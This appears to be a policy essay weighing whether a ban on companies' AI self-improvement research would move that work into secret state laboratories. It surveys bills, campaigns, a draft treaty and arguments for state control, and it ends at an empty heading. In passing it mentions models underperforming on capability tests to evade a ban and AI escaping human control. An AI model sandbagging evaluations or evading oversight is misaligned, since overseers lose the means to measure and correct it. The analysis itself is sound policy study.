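# Would secret government programmes continue AI self-improvement research if companies were barred from it, and does public visibility make the research safer?

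## What would be banned, and what a secret programme is

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to 1965. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that year that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. For decades this was mostly a thought experiment. In 2026 the leading AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing, and campaigners and members of the US Congress called for a law against RSI.

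A common objection to barring companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from AI self-improvement research is that governments would continue it in classified laboratories, where nobody outside could see it going wrong. The strength of this objection depends partly on what a ban would forbid and partly on what "secret" means when a government does the research.

### A matter of degree

AI companies disagree on what counts as RSI. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, some apply the term to any use of feedback from AI to improve models, and others only to AI that improves models fully autonomously. By the looser definition, RSI has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Fully autonomous RSI has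 not happened yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet".

Most of what matters for policy lies between those two definitions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arranges AI research as a ladder with four rungs. The lowest is engineering, which includes writing and debugging code, making it run faster, and managing clusters of chips. The second is conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing the data. The third is ideation, which means proposing new experiments and drawing lessons from old ones. The highest is strategy and leadership, which means deciding which directions to pursue and running whole research campaigns. AI that can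 do only the engineering makes human researchers faster, while AI that can do all four kinds of work can run the research cycle without them. The report adds that evidence about the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. Legislators who wait for that evidence could have little time to act.

They also give two reasons why handing more of the research to AI is risky. People understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, because there is more output and less time to read it. And if progress speeds up, researchers, executives, officials and the public all have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. It is much less clear how far progress would speed up. In one model discussed at the workshop, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and human involvement falls towards zero. In another, the steps that AI cannot do hold back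 all the rest, and people stay closely involved. Participants could not agree on which was more likely, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, since each side can explain away the other's evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents (models that work through a task on their own, running code as they go) finish the tasks researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly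 half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all the research at OpenAI, and some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Success rates for different tasks also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

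Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. By that index, Claude, the company's model, "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and The Rundown AI notes that it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly.

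The figures suggest that by late 2026 AI was doing much of the engineering and a good part of the experimental work, though it failed regularly. People still did the work on the ladder's top rung. OpenAI wrote in September that humans set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide when to scale up or pause, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. AI was starting to contribute on the third rung. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

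Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be safe today. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", where "aligned" means that the systems pursue the goals people intend. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The companies and the campaigners disagree about how far self-improvement should go and who should have the power to stop the companies.

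### What the proposals ask for

The widest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Sanders's office had announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill mainly targets "artificial superintelligence" rather than RSI. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which it defines as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".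 The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere.

The bill covers RSI through a list of warning traits. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the magazine Reason, found that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in it only once, without a definition. The bill instead defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first of the six it lists is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits. The ban includes internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, which is where automated AI research takes place. Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors have themselves said that today's models can automate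 research to build smarter AI. On that reading he seems to be right. The objection is weaker against a bill that openly aims to pause advanced development, although a ban on possession goes much further than a pause.

Casar also said on a podcast in November that a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the larger bill, so the narrow version did not yet have details of its own.

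Ban RSI, the campaign that rallied outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the company's stock-market debut in November, has a more specific proposal. It would prohibit large AI companies from using any model more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally as part of an international treaty. Companies would have to build safeguards into stronger models, like the existing ones against helping with hacking, so that the models refuse such work even for the company's own staff. Testers would try to break those safeguards. The ban would exempt monitoring, as well as safety research that clearly does not make AI more powerful. The campaign wants to keep research from getting ever faster, but would let it continue at its present pace with present tools.

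*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises the problem of whether an RSI ban would cover a coding agent that improves part of a training pipeline, or one that runs the experiments and picks the best result. The campaign's rule avoids this problem by drawing the line at the strength of the model, so the answer depends only on which model did the work. But someone then has to measure how powerful a model is, and the campaign itself mentions the risk that companies will make their models underperform on the test. Someone also has to distinguish safety research from other AI research, which is difficult because a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful as well.

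All of these proposals grew out of worry about companies. A *company ban* binds only private developers, while a *general ban* also binds governments, by statute or by treaty. The campaign's domestic rule is a company ban because it applies to "large AI companies". Its treaty might be a general ban, depending on the wording. The Act is harder to classify because it applies to any "person or entity", and whether that includes a federal agency is a separate legal question.

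### Open, classified and covert work

Governments do plenty of research in the open. They pay universities to do it and they publish the results. A *classified programme* is different: the law makes its content secret, though its existence may be common knowledge. Anyone can find out that the United States designs nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, and very few people may see the designs. A *covert programme* goes a step further, because the government hides or denies that it exists at all. (US law also speaks of "covert action", a narrower term for operations meant to influence events abroad while the government conceals its part in them.)

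People who warn about "secret government AI" rarely say whether they mean a classified laboratory or a covert programme, and the difference matters in practice. A classified laboratory has a known name and address, so journalists can ask about it, legislators can debate its budget and foreign governments can watch the building, even if none of them ever learns what the research found. They can't do this with a covert programme because they don't know it exists.

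The US government has a formal mechanism for both kinds, the special access programme. Ordinary classification has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and anyone who has the right clearance and needs the information for their work can see it. A special access programme adds further rules. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, only a few senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one without special authority from the president. Unless a statute requires the programme, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. Each programme has its own access list, so a top secret clearance alone is not enough for access.

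The Defense Department divides these programmes by whether it admits they exist. It confirms that an *acknowledged* programme exists but keeps the details secret. The existence of an *unacknowledged* programme is itself classified, and people with access may not confirm it to anyone without access. In the terms used above, acknowledged programmes are classified and unacknowledged ones are covert.

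Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year on the department's special access programmes to the congressional committees that oversee defence, and to notify those committees 30 days before starting a new one. The Secretary can waive part of the reporting for an especially sensitive programme, known as a *waived* programme, but must still give the information to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

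### Publication and restricted disclosure

A developer or a government can keep its findings from the public and still disclose them to a regulator, a cleared committee or a chosen evaluator who must keep the details private. Companies publish some findings and disclose others privately, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic and judged that AI was probably already speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

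METR's position looks a little like that of a committee chair briefed on a waived programme. The large difference is that METR could say publicly that Anthropic had withheld something, and whether METR's findings depended on what was withheld. A legislator briefed on an unacknowledged programme normally cannot say that it exists.

The value of restricted disclosure depends on the powers and competence of whoever receives it. A regulator that can halt a training run may do more good with one confidential report than the public could with many published ones, but a regulator without staff may do nothing. Publication reaches people nobody thought to include, such as a rival's engineers or an academic with an unusual specialism, but it also reaches competitors and foreign intelligence services. The Sanders–Casar bill would have an agency monitor frontier models, the most capable in existence,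 at every stage of their life, which is restricted disclosure unless the agency publishes what it learns. OpenAI, by contrast, says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI.

*Public visibility* here means what people outside the developer and the government can learn while the work is under way. Records released forty years later don't count, because nobody can use them to stop an experiment. Private research isn't automatically visible either. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and they thought it possible that an enormous acceleration could take place in secret inside a company.

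### Two questions in one

The objection about secret laboratories combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the work would continue in secret. This depends on whether the ban binds the state, whether a government has the chips and the people to go on without the companies, and whether anyone would find out. The second is that secrecy would make the work more dangerous, which depends on whether outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss. Assessing the second claim requires comparing secret research with company research as it is, including its redactions, rather than with open science.

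A person can accept either claim and reject the other. They might expect the state to take over RSI research but think a guarded laboratory with no product to launch would handle it more carefully than a company in a race. Or they might be very afraid of hidden RSI but doubt that any government could manage it without the companies it had just barred. The objection needs both claims, and its strength also depends on how much of the research would move into secret programmes. A slow secret programme could be worse run than today's company laboratories and still be less dangerous than several of them working at full speed.

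## The argument that a ban on companies would move the work into secret state laboratories

This report uses *displacement argument* for the objection that a ban would move the research into secret state laboratories instead of ending it. According to this argument, if Congress barred OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from letting AI do AI research, the chips, the trained models and the people who know how to use them would all still exist. Defence officials would still think the technology could decide a war, and they couldn't be sure that China had stopped. They would ask for a national security exemption, or find one in the wording of the law, and hire the researchers the law had put out of work.

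On this view, once the research moves into secret state laboratories, no outside evaluator publishes reports on it, staff can't talk to journalists, and there are no customers to notice a model behaving strangely. The sponsors are military and intelligence agencies, which probably care more about offensive uses than a company selling to the public does. A few officials control a capability that voters have never heard of. If an experiment starts to go wrong, the person who would have spotted the problem may not have the clearance to see it. The ban would therefore replace research that outsiders could partly see with research that is entirely hidden from them.

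### Who makes the argument

Published writers usually make only parts of this argument, and they mostly worry about foreign governments. One of the closest statements to the full argument appears in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*. The article reports that a coalition of technology leaders and scholars warned regulators that a blanket prohibition would "drive research underground" or "into the hands of less trustworthy state actors". The quoted words are the outlet's paraphrase, and they don't specify which states are less trustworthy.

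Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* reduces the argument to a slogan: "If it is outlawed, only outlaws will have it." It argues that after a Western ban, research would move to places like China, which it says already has "stealth state projects". It adds that North Korea or Iran might pursue superintelligence covertly, and that criminals might build on leaked code.

Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill also talk about China. In a statement published the day Sanders's office announced the bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that a ban would therefore give up the American lead while the underlying risks remained. He did not mention secret laboratories in the United States.

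Of the companies, Anthropic has come closest to making this argument. In June 2026, discussing why arms control for AI is difficult, it warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that the incentive to cheat is enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the passage in its own analysis of the problem. Anthropic was describing anyone who breaks an agreement, whether a rival company or a state laboratory.

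China's programmes already exist, so an American ban would not create them, though it might change how much effort China puts into them. But a new classified programme in the United States, staffed by former Anthropic employees, would be a consequence of the ban. People worried about China therefore have a reason to want an international ban, and those worried about secret American laboratories have a reason to want the ban to bind the American government.

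Some other objections to a ban concern the powers it would give the state, rather than research moving into secret laboratories. On a DealBook panel in November, as Constantin reports in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), the entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was worried about what it would take to enforce the ban. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), object that the bill would give the government control of the technology and of the firms that develop it, a power it would hold openly.

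Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, doesn't want to slow self-improvement. He wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", because he fears a power imbalance between whoever has the best model and everyone else. Like people who make the displacement argument, he distrusts concentrating capability in a few organisations. But he was criticising Anthropic for using its top model on its own frontier research, so his remedy would open up the companies as well.

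### What has to be true

For a company ban to backfire in this way, five things have to be true:

- States want the capability.
- The ban does not stop them.
- They can continue without the companies.
- The work stays hidden.
- Hidden work is more dangerous than visible work.

A critic can attack any of these, but the attacks do different amounts of damage.

The argument fails unless states want the capability, but that is also its hardest premise to deny. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, describes superintelligence as a possible source of "unmatched strategic advantage". It also cites a formal recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project", named after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

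Still, a government can want an advantage and be wary of the research that leads to it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three AI companies privately told US officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause that work. The officials included staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and so has as much reason as anyone to want the result. One of their fears was that China would steal it. The request is therefore weak evidence that the government would leave a dangerous capability alone, because officials who stop a company's research for fear that a rival might steal it could well decide to do the research themselves somewhere more secure.

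The argument that a ban would move the work into secret state laboratories applies fully to a ban that covers only companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a broader agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit both large training runs and dangerous research, with verification because the parties don't trust each other. Since this agreement would also bind governments, the work would move into secret state laboratories only if governments cheated.

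A person can also accept that a ban on companies would leave states free to continue the research, and still support the ban. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* concedes that a plan cannot prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it. The campaign group still thinks it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system also threatens the country that builds it. So the claim that a ban would not be enough is separate from the claim that it would make things worse. The displacement argument makes the second claim, but evidence that other programmes would survive a ban supports only the first.

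A state's ability to continue the research without the companies is a matter of degree. In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a ban on AI research as well as on large training runs. They accept that some people might set up an underground network to share results, but they expect that research "would slow down a lot if it were illegal". This is persuasive for private researchers breaking the law, who would have to hide from the police and could not easily raise money, but less persuasive for a classified laboratory, where the work would be legal and funded by the state. Such a laboratory would be limited by its supply of chips and staff, and how severely would depend on whether the government may hire the companies as contractors. If it may, the companies could continue much the same work under a "company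 ban", with the government as their customer.

A programme as large as today's company laboratories would be hard to hide, because it needs enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many specialists whose colleagues would notice if they disappeared. A small programme is easier to hide but presumably slower. The argument is most alarming when it assumes a programme that is both large and hidden, so a critic should ask whether one could be both. Anthropic's remark about missile silos partly answers this, since a training run looks from outside like any other use of a data centre.

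Even if the critic is right that people would notice, part of the argument still holds. People would know the programme existed, but its work would be classified, and outside engineers still could not check its safety work. How much that matters depends on the argument's last premise, that hidden work is more dangerous.

### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this question early, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), though he compared open with closed development rather than companies with states. He distinguished openness about source code, science, safety methods, a system's capabilities, and the developer's plans for it, and asked how each kind would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build an advanced system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls such a system to use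 it for the common good.

Bostrom suggested that secrecy may hold back safety more than capability, although it keeps outside experts from improving either. A team gets plenty of objective feedback about what its system can do but much less about whether the system is safe, so optimism is more likely to distort its judgement of safety. Outsiders who don't share that optimism can correct it. They may also be more willing than insiders to work on safety, which benefits everyone no matter who does it. This last point could reverse for an unusually conscientious team, because letting outsiders in might dilute its concern for safety.

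That supports the displacement argument, but Bostrom also gave a reason why secret work could be safer. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers end up close together, and a leader who stops to fix something loses the lead. His example is a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A team could take those six months if it were a year ahead, but probably not if a rival were a few weeks behind. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower.

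He ended up favouring partial openness, in which developers share safety methods and outsiders can contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. None of this requires publishing the code. A classified programme could in principle do some of it by bringing in cleared outside reviewers, but letting the public judge its plans would be much harder.

Theory alone doesn't settle whether a secret programme is more dangerous. One classified laboratory far ahead of everyone else would have fewer outsiders to correct it but more time to be careful. Several governments racing in secret would be worse off, because each would lack outside correction and might also rush for fear of a rival whose progress it could not see.

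Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see exactly when and where to step in. Openness about science and code might make it less likely, by spreading the technology too widely for one government to take over. If he is right about capabilities, research could end up in a state laboratory even without a ban. The companies could carry on and announce impressive progress, and the state might then want to take over a much more advanced programme than the one a ban would have left behind.

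### An illustration with numbers

Even if all five premises hold, a ban might reduce the total danger because there would be much less research. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much more dangerous the secret work would have to be to offset this.

Let *s* be the amount of work that continues in secret because of the ban, as a fraction of today's company effort. Let *k* be how many times as dangerous a unit of that secret work is as a unit of today's company work, which is "open" only in the sense that outsiders can see some of it. Call today's danger 1. If the ban ends all the company work, the danger afterwards is *s* × *k*, and the ban raises the risk only if

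*s* × *k* > 1.

If 5% of today's effort continues in secret, the ban is harmful only if secret research is more than 20 times as dangerous as company research per unit of effort. If 25% continues, it must be more than 4 times as dangerous. If the state takes over the entire effort, any extra danger makes the ban harmful.

The formula holds only if the ban stops all of the companies' work. If they continued 40% of it, legally or otherwise, the ban would remove only 60% of the open danger. Secret work at 5% would then need to be more than 12 times as dangerous, instead of 20.

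If a Chinese laboratory or an existing American classified project would do exactly the same work with or without a ban, it adds the same danger to both sides of the comparison and does not change the threshold for *k*. Counting all the world's secret research against a ban therefore overstates the danger the ban would add. But the more danger these programmes pose, the smaller the share of the total danger a ban can remove.

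But foreign programmes might well react to a ban. Suppose *s* is 5% and *k* is 10, so that the displaced American work carries half of today's danger. Suppose also that other governments see a chance to take the lead and add work equal to 10% of today's company effort, each unit six times as dangerous. That adds 0.6 to the 0.5, for a total of 1.1 times today's danger, so the ban has raised the risk. Foreign programmes could instead slow down, because they would have less American progress to copy or steal and less reason to hurry. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) treats the decision to start RSI as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A game describes two governments better than a fixed *s* does, because each would choose the size of its programme partly by guessing the size of the other's.

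The formula also doesn't account for how long the research would take. If progress were proportional to effort, a programme with 5% of today's effort would need twenty years to do what the companies do in one. Progress is rarely proportional to effort, because many teams duplicate work and get in each other's way. If progress instead grew with the square root of effort, the small programme would need about four and a half years. That would still be a useful delay, but AI that does the research itself could shorten it further.

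The most serious problem with the simple multiplication is that the danger may come almost entirely from reaching a certain level of capability, such as a system that can improve itself without people and escape their control. A secret programme, however careless, would then add almost no risk of that kind unless it reached that level, at which point it could be as dangerous as the whole industry. Suppose the companies have a 90% chance of reaching that level, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, which makes 9% overall. Suppose the secret programme, with a twentieth of the effort, still has a 30% chance of reaching it. The ban then raises the risk if the secret programme's chance of disaster on reaching that level is above 30%, which is three times the companies' chance, whereas the first calculation required the programme to be twenty times as dangerous.

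The displacement argument should persuade people more if they think company research is fairly safe and secret research is not. It should persuade people less if they are very afraid of RSI, because a chance of disaster can't go above 100%. Someone who thinks the companies have a 50% chance of disaster once they reach the threshold can believe that a secret laboratory is at most twice as dangerous. If the companies have a 90% chance of reaching the threshold and a secret laboratory has a 30% chance, the ban still lowers the risk from 45% to at most 30%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. On their view, secrecy hardly affects the danger once a programme gets there, so they are concerned with whether the secret programme would get there and how soon.

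Finally, *k* depends on the ban. Companies do a lot of safety research on their own strongest models, and a broad ban could stop that research too. The secret programme would then start with poorer safety methods, which would raise *k*. A ban that left safety research alone, as the Ban RSI campaign wants, could lower *k* if the delay gave researchers time to find and publish better methods, because staff in a classified laboratory can read public papers.

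## The opposing views: ban governments too, or put the work under state control

People who make the displacement argument usually conclude that a ban on companies would do more harm than good. Others agree that states would continue the research, but some of them want the ban to cover governments too, and some want the government to take over the research because they think it could do the work more safely than competing companies.

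### An agreement that binds states

The most detailed plan for a general ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a national ban would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore have to lead a coalition of nearly all countries, offering access to AI infrastructure to those that joined and threatening sanctions against those that didn't.

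The treaty would limit both chips and research. The draft sets its limits on training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and exempt smaller runs from both. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored building. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years.

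Restricting only chips or only research would let AI keep improving, because progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, which amounts to a hundredfold in a little over four years. If governments limited only chips, a model that now needs a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would by then need one of 10²², small enough to escape monitoring, and in time an ordinary computer might be enough. A single advance can also reduce the computing needed sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. If governments limited only research, developers could still use existing methods to train on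 more chips.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and want to exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think inspectors could check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

One of the draft's assumptions about recursive self-improvement now looks out of date. The draft, from November 2025, controls the training of new models but mostly leaves people free to use existing ones. According to the draft, this works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained AI that can substantially automate AI research. Such a model could keep finding better algorithms simply by running, so governments would have to control how people used it, which is much more intrusive. By the companies' own figures, models were already doing a good part of the engineering and experimental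 work by autumn 2026. People can argue about whether that is "substantial", but a treaty signed now would probably have to police the use of models too, including inside military laboratories.

Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects in member countries as one of two main threats to their draft agreement, along with countries that never join. In 2025 they thought that large secret state AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, and that delay would make them more likely as governments realised what was at stake. They also chose to let existing chips survive to win political support, which leaves a government that abandons the agreement a fast route to superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more.

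They admit other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. The halt might have to last decades, and there is no political will for it today. They reply to people who fear authoritarianism that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is slightly odd because they doubt that anyone could control one, but it should worry readers who are more optimistic about control.

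### Beginning with one country

ControlAI's approach is to have one country ban superintelligence and then press the others to follow. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page calls a domestic prohibition "a first step toward an international agreement". The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

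ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, to monitor and restrict whatever leads towards it, and to make "demonstrable progress" towards an international ban. The Home Secretary would be legally required to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold or co-host ministerial meetings on it at least twice a year, and report to Parliament annually. The bill's prohibitions bind the Crown, meaning the British state, so it aims to be a general ban within the UK.

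The bill is also more precise about RSI than the Sanders–Casar bill. It would criminalise work towards AI that does AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it sets or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer could therefore still have an agent write the code for an experiment that a person designed, but an agent that chose its own experiments would need a person's approval first. This puts the limit around ideation, the third rung of the Georgetown workshop's ladder.

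The bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" when it defines dangerous skills such as hacking, but its definition of automated research has no such wording. A nearly automatic laboratory might therefore stay within the law if a manager approved forty proposals a day without reading them.

Sobel also disputes the premise that states want the capability. In PoliticsHome, he repeated ControlAI's point that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, and called such a system "a threat actor in its own right". A government that believed this would have no reason to continue in secret. But officials could want a slightly better codebreaker without believing they can control a superintelligence, and a series of modest, useful improvements could take them most of the way to building one.

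The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wants immediate limits on companies and a later deal between states. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. Governments would meanwhile invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement including China and the United States. Brakel asks nothing of governments' own AI programmes during that period, so the displacement argument applies to it, however long the hardware takes.

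### What criminal law and stigma can do

A ban could be worth having even if some people broke it. In *Why a research ban?*, part of their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a law against publishing better algorithms would stop almost every company and "perhaps 99.9 percent of people". Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their funding. They offer no data for the figure, but if it were right and at most tens of thousands of people had the skills to do this research, fewer than a hundred would continue.

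Individuals could face life imprisonment under the British bill and up to 20 years in prison under the American bill. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office compares the American maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

A government could still recruit as many people as it liked if the ban covered only companies, but under a general ban officials would have to ask scientists to commit a crime or obtain an exemption that other people might notice. Staff who wanted to report the work would also have legal backing, and ControlAI's bill would give them an anonymous channel and immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach.

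Stigma depends more on what scientists believe. A scientist who thinks the research could kill everyone has a strong reason to refuse the job, while one who thinks the danger is China finishing first might feel obliged to take it. Laws and stigma could therefore shrink secret research a great deal in a country where most experts shared MIRI's fears, but much less in one where they mainly feared a rival.

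### The case for a state project

Supporters of state control think the research belongs in a guarded government programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this in June 2024 in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He thought this could happen without outright nationalisation. The companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. In late 2026 his deadline had not yet passed, but the leading companies were still competitors and Anthropic had just listed on the stock market.

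His first reason was that a private company probably couldn't stop China's intelligence service from stealing its models if that became the service's top priority. Preventing such theft would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres, much of which only a government could provide. Theft would also undo a careful developer's safety work, since the thief could run the same model without the precautions.

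Aschenbrenner also thought a government chain of command would take decisions about safety delays more seriously than start-ups under commercial pressure from one another. He imagined a developer with ambiguous safety test results deciding whether to delay its next training run by three months, while intelligence reports say that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. A merged project could use some of its lead over China for the delay, which is the advantage Bostrom saw in having one developer well ahead.

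He also argued that a superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that chief executives should not command it. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments. He wrote that the special boards meant to restrain AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Aschenbrenner had doubts about the government's competence. He recalled that early in American atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000. He also didn't want to copy the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even Congress and the vice-president hadn't known about, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. He was therefore proposing a classified programme whose existence would be public, which is much less alarming than the covert one some critics of a ban have in mind.

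A state monopoly would need something like a company ban to keep everyone else out. Its supporters want the work moved into a state laboratory, so they can accept most of the displacement argument and deny only its last premise, that the work would be more dangerous there.

Whether state control would be safer depends on how the government ran the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to create such a project, but describes what a careful one would need. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse a training run, and the board would limit what AI systems could do in automated research. Staff could object formally through a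 representative, to protect their anonymity.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an alert system that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast warnings are useful only if leaders are willing to act on them. She also thinks a careless project could damage national security more than leaving the companies alone would.

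Some arguments for state control are about who holds power rather than safety. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), objects to leaving "a weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of oligarchs, an objection that would apply even if the companies were careful. Thierer opposes state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He says every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety and jobs.

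### Why a single project might be worse

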